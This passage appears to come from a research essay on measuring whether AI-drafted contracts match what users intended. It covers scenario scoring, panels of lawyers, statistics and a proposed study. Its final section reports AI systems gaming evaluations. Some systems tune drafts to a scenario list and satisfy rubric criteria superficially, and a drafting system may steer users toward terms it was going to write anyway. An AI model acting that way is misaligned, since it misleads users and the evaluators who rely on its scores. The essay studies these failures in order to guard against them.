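A study of contracts can guard against this by also scoring a draft written from only the words "logo design contract". If that draft scores nearly as well as the one written from the designer's full request, the scenarios are testing knowledge of customary terms rather than fidelity to the designer's intent.

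The scenarios should come from several sources. Court cases and complaints show what goes wrong in similar deals, lawyers know which rare events are expensive, and users can add whatever worries them. Researchers can also use the draft itself, writing a situation that each clause would decide. This would bring up the indemnity even if nobody had thought of lawsuits.

Scenarios that the draft does not address still have to be scored, using the outcome that the law's default rule would give. Leaving them out would reward omissions. This effect can be large. When Goel and colleagues scored their system and an older one only on functions that every system had included, and only where every program could be built, the two systems scored 95% and 76%. When missing functions and failed programs counted as errors, they scored 72.9% and 39.3%.

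### Who decides what the document does

A study has to rely on predictions of what a court would hold, and it needs more than one lawyer to make them. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a shared scoring guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had 0.96. By the usual formula for averaging, three professors would have reached about 0.81. Predicting the result of a clear clause should be easier than grading an essay, so three lawyers per contract may be enough for most scenarios.

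When lawyers disagree, the score should reflect it. Suppose five lawyers consider whether "fees for unaccepted work" includes the deposit, and three think the designer must refund it. Then m(s) for the client's cancellation can be 0.6 instead of 1, which reduces its contribution to the expected loss from $60 to $36. It would be better, though, to ask each lawyer how likely a court is to order the refund and average their answers, because the share of lawyers who favor a refund is not the probability that a court would order one.

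A panel of ordinary readers, made up of freelancers and their clients, could show what each side would think the contract means without legal advice. This is useful because many disagreements end before anyone calls a lawyer. But the panel would not know that California voids the bakery's ban on working for rivals.

Models could read far more contracts than lawyers could, but a panel of models may make a disputed clause look settled. Nagl reports a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules left open. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was also defensible. Posner and Saran found that a model applied precedent more faithfully than real judges had, but someone in a dispute needs to know what real judges would do. For now, models seem better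 suited to sorting scenarios than to deciding them. Lawyers would then read every scenario with a lot of money at stake, plus a random sample of the rest to check the models.

Whoever reads the contract should not see the user's request, because even a careful lawyer who knows that the designer wanted to keep the deposit may read that meaning into a vague clause. The models that did the restating in the software tests showed a similar weakness.

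### How many scenarios are enough

A draft can match the user's intent in every scenario on a short list and still miss it in others. Suppose a draft gives the right result in all 60 scenarios tested, drawn independently from those that could arise. If the true rate of mismatches were 5%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So a true rate just under 5% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of scenarios approximates the highest rate compatible with seeing no mismatches, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 scenarios without a mismatch.

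The scenarios also have to be independent, and scenarios about the same contract rarely are. Ten versions of a late payment all depend on one clause, so they provide little more evidence than a single version would.

Random drawing also misses rare disasters. If a lawsuit has a 1% chance of happening, a random sample of 60 scenarios would contain no lawsuit about 55% of the time. A researcher should therefore include expensive scenarios deliberately and weight each by its real probability.

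To judge an AI system rather than one draft, researchers also need many users. If they tested one designer's contract with three hundred scenarios, they would learn a lot about that contract but very little about whether the system would draft another person's will as that person intended.

### What existing scores capture

Most of the usual ways of scoring legal drafts measure something related to fidelity to intent, but none of them compares the result the user wants with the result the document gives.

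| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Points that a competent document should cover | Wishes that the expert does not know about |
| Maximum-severity rule | A single very bad term in a good draft | Whether the user wanted the term, and how likely it is to matter |
| AI judge given the request | Clauses that contradict the request | Points that the request leaves out |
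| Similarity to a reference text | Unwanted changes between two versions | Whether the reference text was right |
| Later disputes | Real losses | Faults that no event has yet exposed |

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points attached. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI judge agreed with lawyers on 79.36% of the criteria, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.589. The annotation cost about $154,000.

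Such criteria describe a good answer to the question, regardless of who asked it. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that lawyers rated Thomson Reuters' own legal AI on four qualities that also don't depend on who asked: correctness, completeness, readability and overall judgment. A draft containing clause (a) could do well on all four.

However, the format is easy to adapt. "The client does not own the logo before paying $2,000" is also a yes-or-no criterion, and a rubric of such sentences, taken from the designer's own answers, would come close to the scenario score.

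Lawyers may not apply a general rubric well. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers assessed them. The order produced by comparing answers in pairs correlated with the intended order at 0.908, while the correlation for rubric scores was 0.150. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

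The better answers were usually longer, and under the study's assumptions about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length. This would be a serious flaw in a test of contracts, because a longer draft has more room for terms the user never asked for. Comparing two drafts also shows which is better but not whether either is what the user wanted.

**The maximum-severity rule.** The LENS-CRAFT rubric by Narayanan and Singh gives a clause the worst of its ratings on nine qualities, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5:

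R(x) = max s_d(x)

Here x is the clause, d is one of the qualities, and s_d(x) is the clause's score on that quality. Suppose the designer's indemnity gets a 4 for risk allocation and a 1 for everything else. The average is 1.33, which looks nearly perfect, but the rule gives 4. Narayanan and Singh reject averaging for this reason. The models they tested were strongest on form and structure, so an average would let good grammar offset a flaw that might lead a court to refuse to enforce the clause.

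The argument is sound, but the rule is sensitive to grading errors. If a panel wrongly gave a high score on each quality 5% of the time, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag 37% of faultless clauses. Like the worst-case figure, the rule also doesn't account for how likely the harm is.

Only one of the nine qualities, "Scenario Alignment", comes close to measuring whether a clause matches the user's intent. It is a measure of how well the clause fits the business model, the parties' roles, the size of the deal and the industry. Clause (a) might well pass, because designers often assign their rights on creation.

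An AI judge that reads both the request and the draft can catch a clause that contradicts the request, but its false alarms matter as much as the mistakes it catches. Goel and colleagues planted mistakes in programs and kept an unaltered copy of each. An AI judge caught 65% of the mistakes but also flagged 80% of the unaltered programs. When the judge had to prove each fault by running the program, false alarms fell to 40%, but it caught only 30% of the mistakes.

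AI models that grade legal writing can be too generous about its substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written judgments from a Polish exam for members of a procurement appeals board. It had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. Nagl reports that GPT-4o gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the official committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three. The model and the committee broadly agreed about style but disagreed about the logic and the use of legal provisions, which are also where a contract would go wrong.

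GPT-4o is an old model, and AI judges do better with criteria written for the particular task. Nagl considers such criteria the most effective way to bring AI judges' grades closer to those of human graders. *PLawBench* sensibly chose its AI judge based on agreement with three legal experts.

**Similarity scores** compare a text with a reference text by counting shared words or comparing numerical representations of meaning. According to Nagl, two common similarity scores correlated with experts' judgments of legal summaries at no more than 0.21. The scores are even less suited to contracts, because replacing "upon creation" with "upon full payment" barely changes the wording but decides who owns the logo, while a faithful version in plain English might share few words with the reference.

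Counting later disputes measures real harm. But a client can refuse to pay even under a perfectly faithful contract, and a designer with a good contract may be more willing to sue. Yang and colleagues similarly note that a strong legal brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge. Disputes would be much more informative if users had recorded beforehand what they wanted, because a researcher could then check whether each disputed contract gave the user that result.

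### A study that could be run

A first study is already feasible. It could recruit 240 freelancers without legal training in one US state, each about to start a real job. They would describe the deal in their own words and answer 20 scenario questions. An AI system would then draft each contract from the description, without seeing the scenario answers. For a random half of the freelancers, the system would ask five questions of its own before drafting.

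Three lawyers would read each draft without knowing the description, the answers or the group, and predict the result in every scenario. Comparing their predictions with the freelancers' answers would give the first estimate of how often AI-drafted contracts depart from what real users want, and would show how much the five questions help.

The researchers would then plant four departures in a copy of each draft, based on the freelancer's answers: a changed condition, a contradicted wish, an omission and an unwelcome silent default. They would also reword four other clauses without changing their effect, and the lawyers would confirm both kinds of change. Without the harmless rewordings, someone who objected to every odd-looking sentence would appear to be an excellent checker. The specification tests by Amster and colleagues included rewrites that kept their meaning for the same reason,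 and these made up about a third of the examples.

A few days later, each freelancer would spend 20 minutes checking the altered copy in one of four ways, again chosen at random:

- reading the draft
- reading a plain-language restatement of it
- running a scenario test, with scenarios they had not seen before
- asking a chatbot whether the draft matches their description

The main results would be the share of planted departures that each group caught and the share of harmless rewordings it wrongly rejected. Afterward, every freelancer would learn about the alterations and receive a contract corrected by a lawyer, so nobody would sign a sabotaged draft.

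The altered copies would still contain the AI system's own departures, which the researchers should report separately. Success with planted mistakes may not carry over to real ones. In the smart-contract study, a checking program written from the complete requirements exposed 87.5% of planted mistakes that were specific to a contract. But where newly generated programs actually differed from the originals, its results favored the original only 31.6% of the time. Most of the real faults were extra restrictions that were not in the requirements, the software equivalent of silent defaults, and the checking program tended to include the same restrictions.

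The lawyers' predictions would be the main expense. With 240 drafts, 20 scenarios and three lawyers, the study would need 14,400 predictions. At three minutes each, that is 720 hours, or $90,000 at $125 an hour, the rate at which Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company. Interviews, planting and the final corrections would add to the cost.

The 60 people in each group would each have four chances to catch a planted departure, for a total of 240 per group. Because one person's four attempts are related, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be roughly 11 percentage points. The study could therefore distinguish a method that catches 60% of departures from one that catches 40%, but not from one that catches 55%.

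Such a study would probably overstate how well people check documents at home. Answering 20 questions makes anyone think harder about a deal, and participants who know they are in a study tend to read carefully. The comparison between the four methods should be less biased, since every group has the same advantage. The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success. Goel and colleagues did this for most of their 36 criteria and reported that 18 had failed.

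### Drafts tuned to the test

Once a score matters, developers will train systems to raise it. A system trained on the scenario list could write a clause for each item and neglect everything else. It might state who owns the logo if the client pays none of the last $1,000, a scenario on the list, but leave it unclear who owns the logo if the client pays $900.

Research on rubrics suggests that the worry is justified. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that listing what judges should look at also permits them to ignore everything else. It also describes a proof that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, the resulting score is uncorrelated with some true goal. The paper reports that models in training do find ways to satisfy criteria superficially, and that some developers add new criteria as each trick appears.

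The objection is strongest when everybody shares one public list of scenarios. It is weaker when the scenarios come from the particular user, because a draft tuned to the designer's own answers about payment and cancellation does what the designer asked. The draft could still fail in scenarios slightly different from those on the list.

Researchers can measure how much a system tunes its draft to the test scenarios by keeping half of them hidden until the draft is finished. Some of the hidden scenarios can be made by changing a single fact in one the system has seen. If a draft matches 95% of the visible scenarios and 70% of the hidden ones, the 25-point gap shows how much of the score comes from tuning. Writing new scenarios for each round of testing would keep the hidden half from leaking into training.

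A developer could also raise the score without changing the draft. One way is to choose easy scenarios, as the research on surrogates suggests. Another is to let the drafting system interview the user. If the system suggests the usual terms as it asks questions, it can lead people to want what it was going to write anyway. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the scenarios and ask the questions.

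The scoring rules need testing too. An outside audit of an earlier version of the smart-contract scorer found four ways a wrong program could get full marks. With the flaws corrected, the share of the best system's programs that passed every test fell from 43.9% to 19.6%, although the ranking of the systems stayed the same. A simple way to test a contract scorer is to give it drafts with known errors, such as one that never mentions cancellation, and see whether any gets a perfect score.
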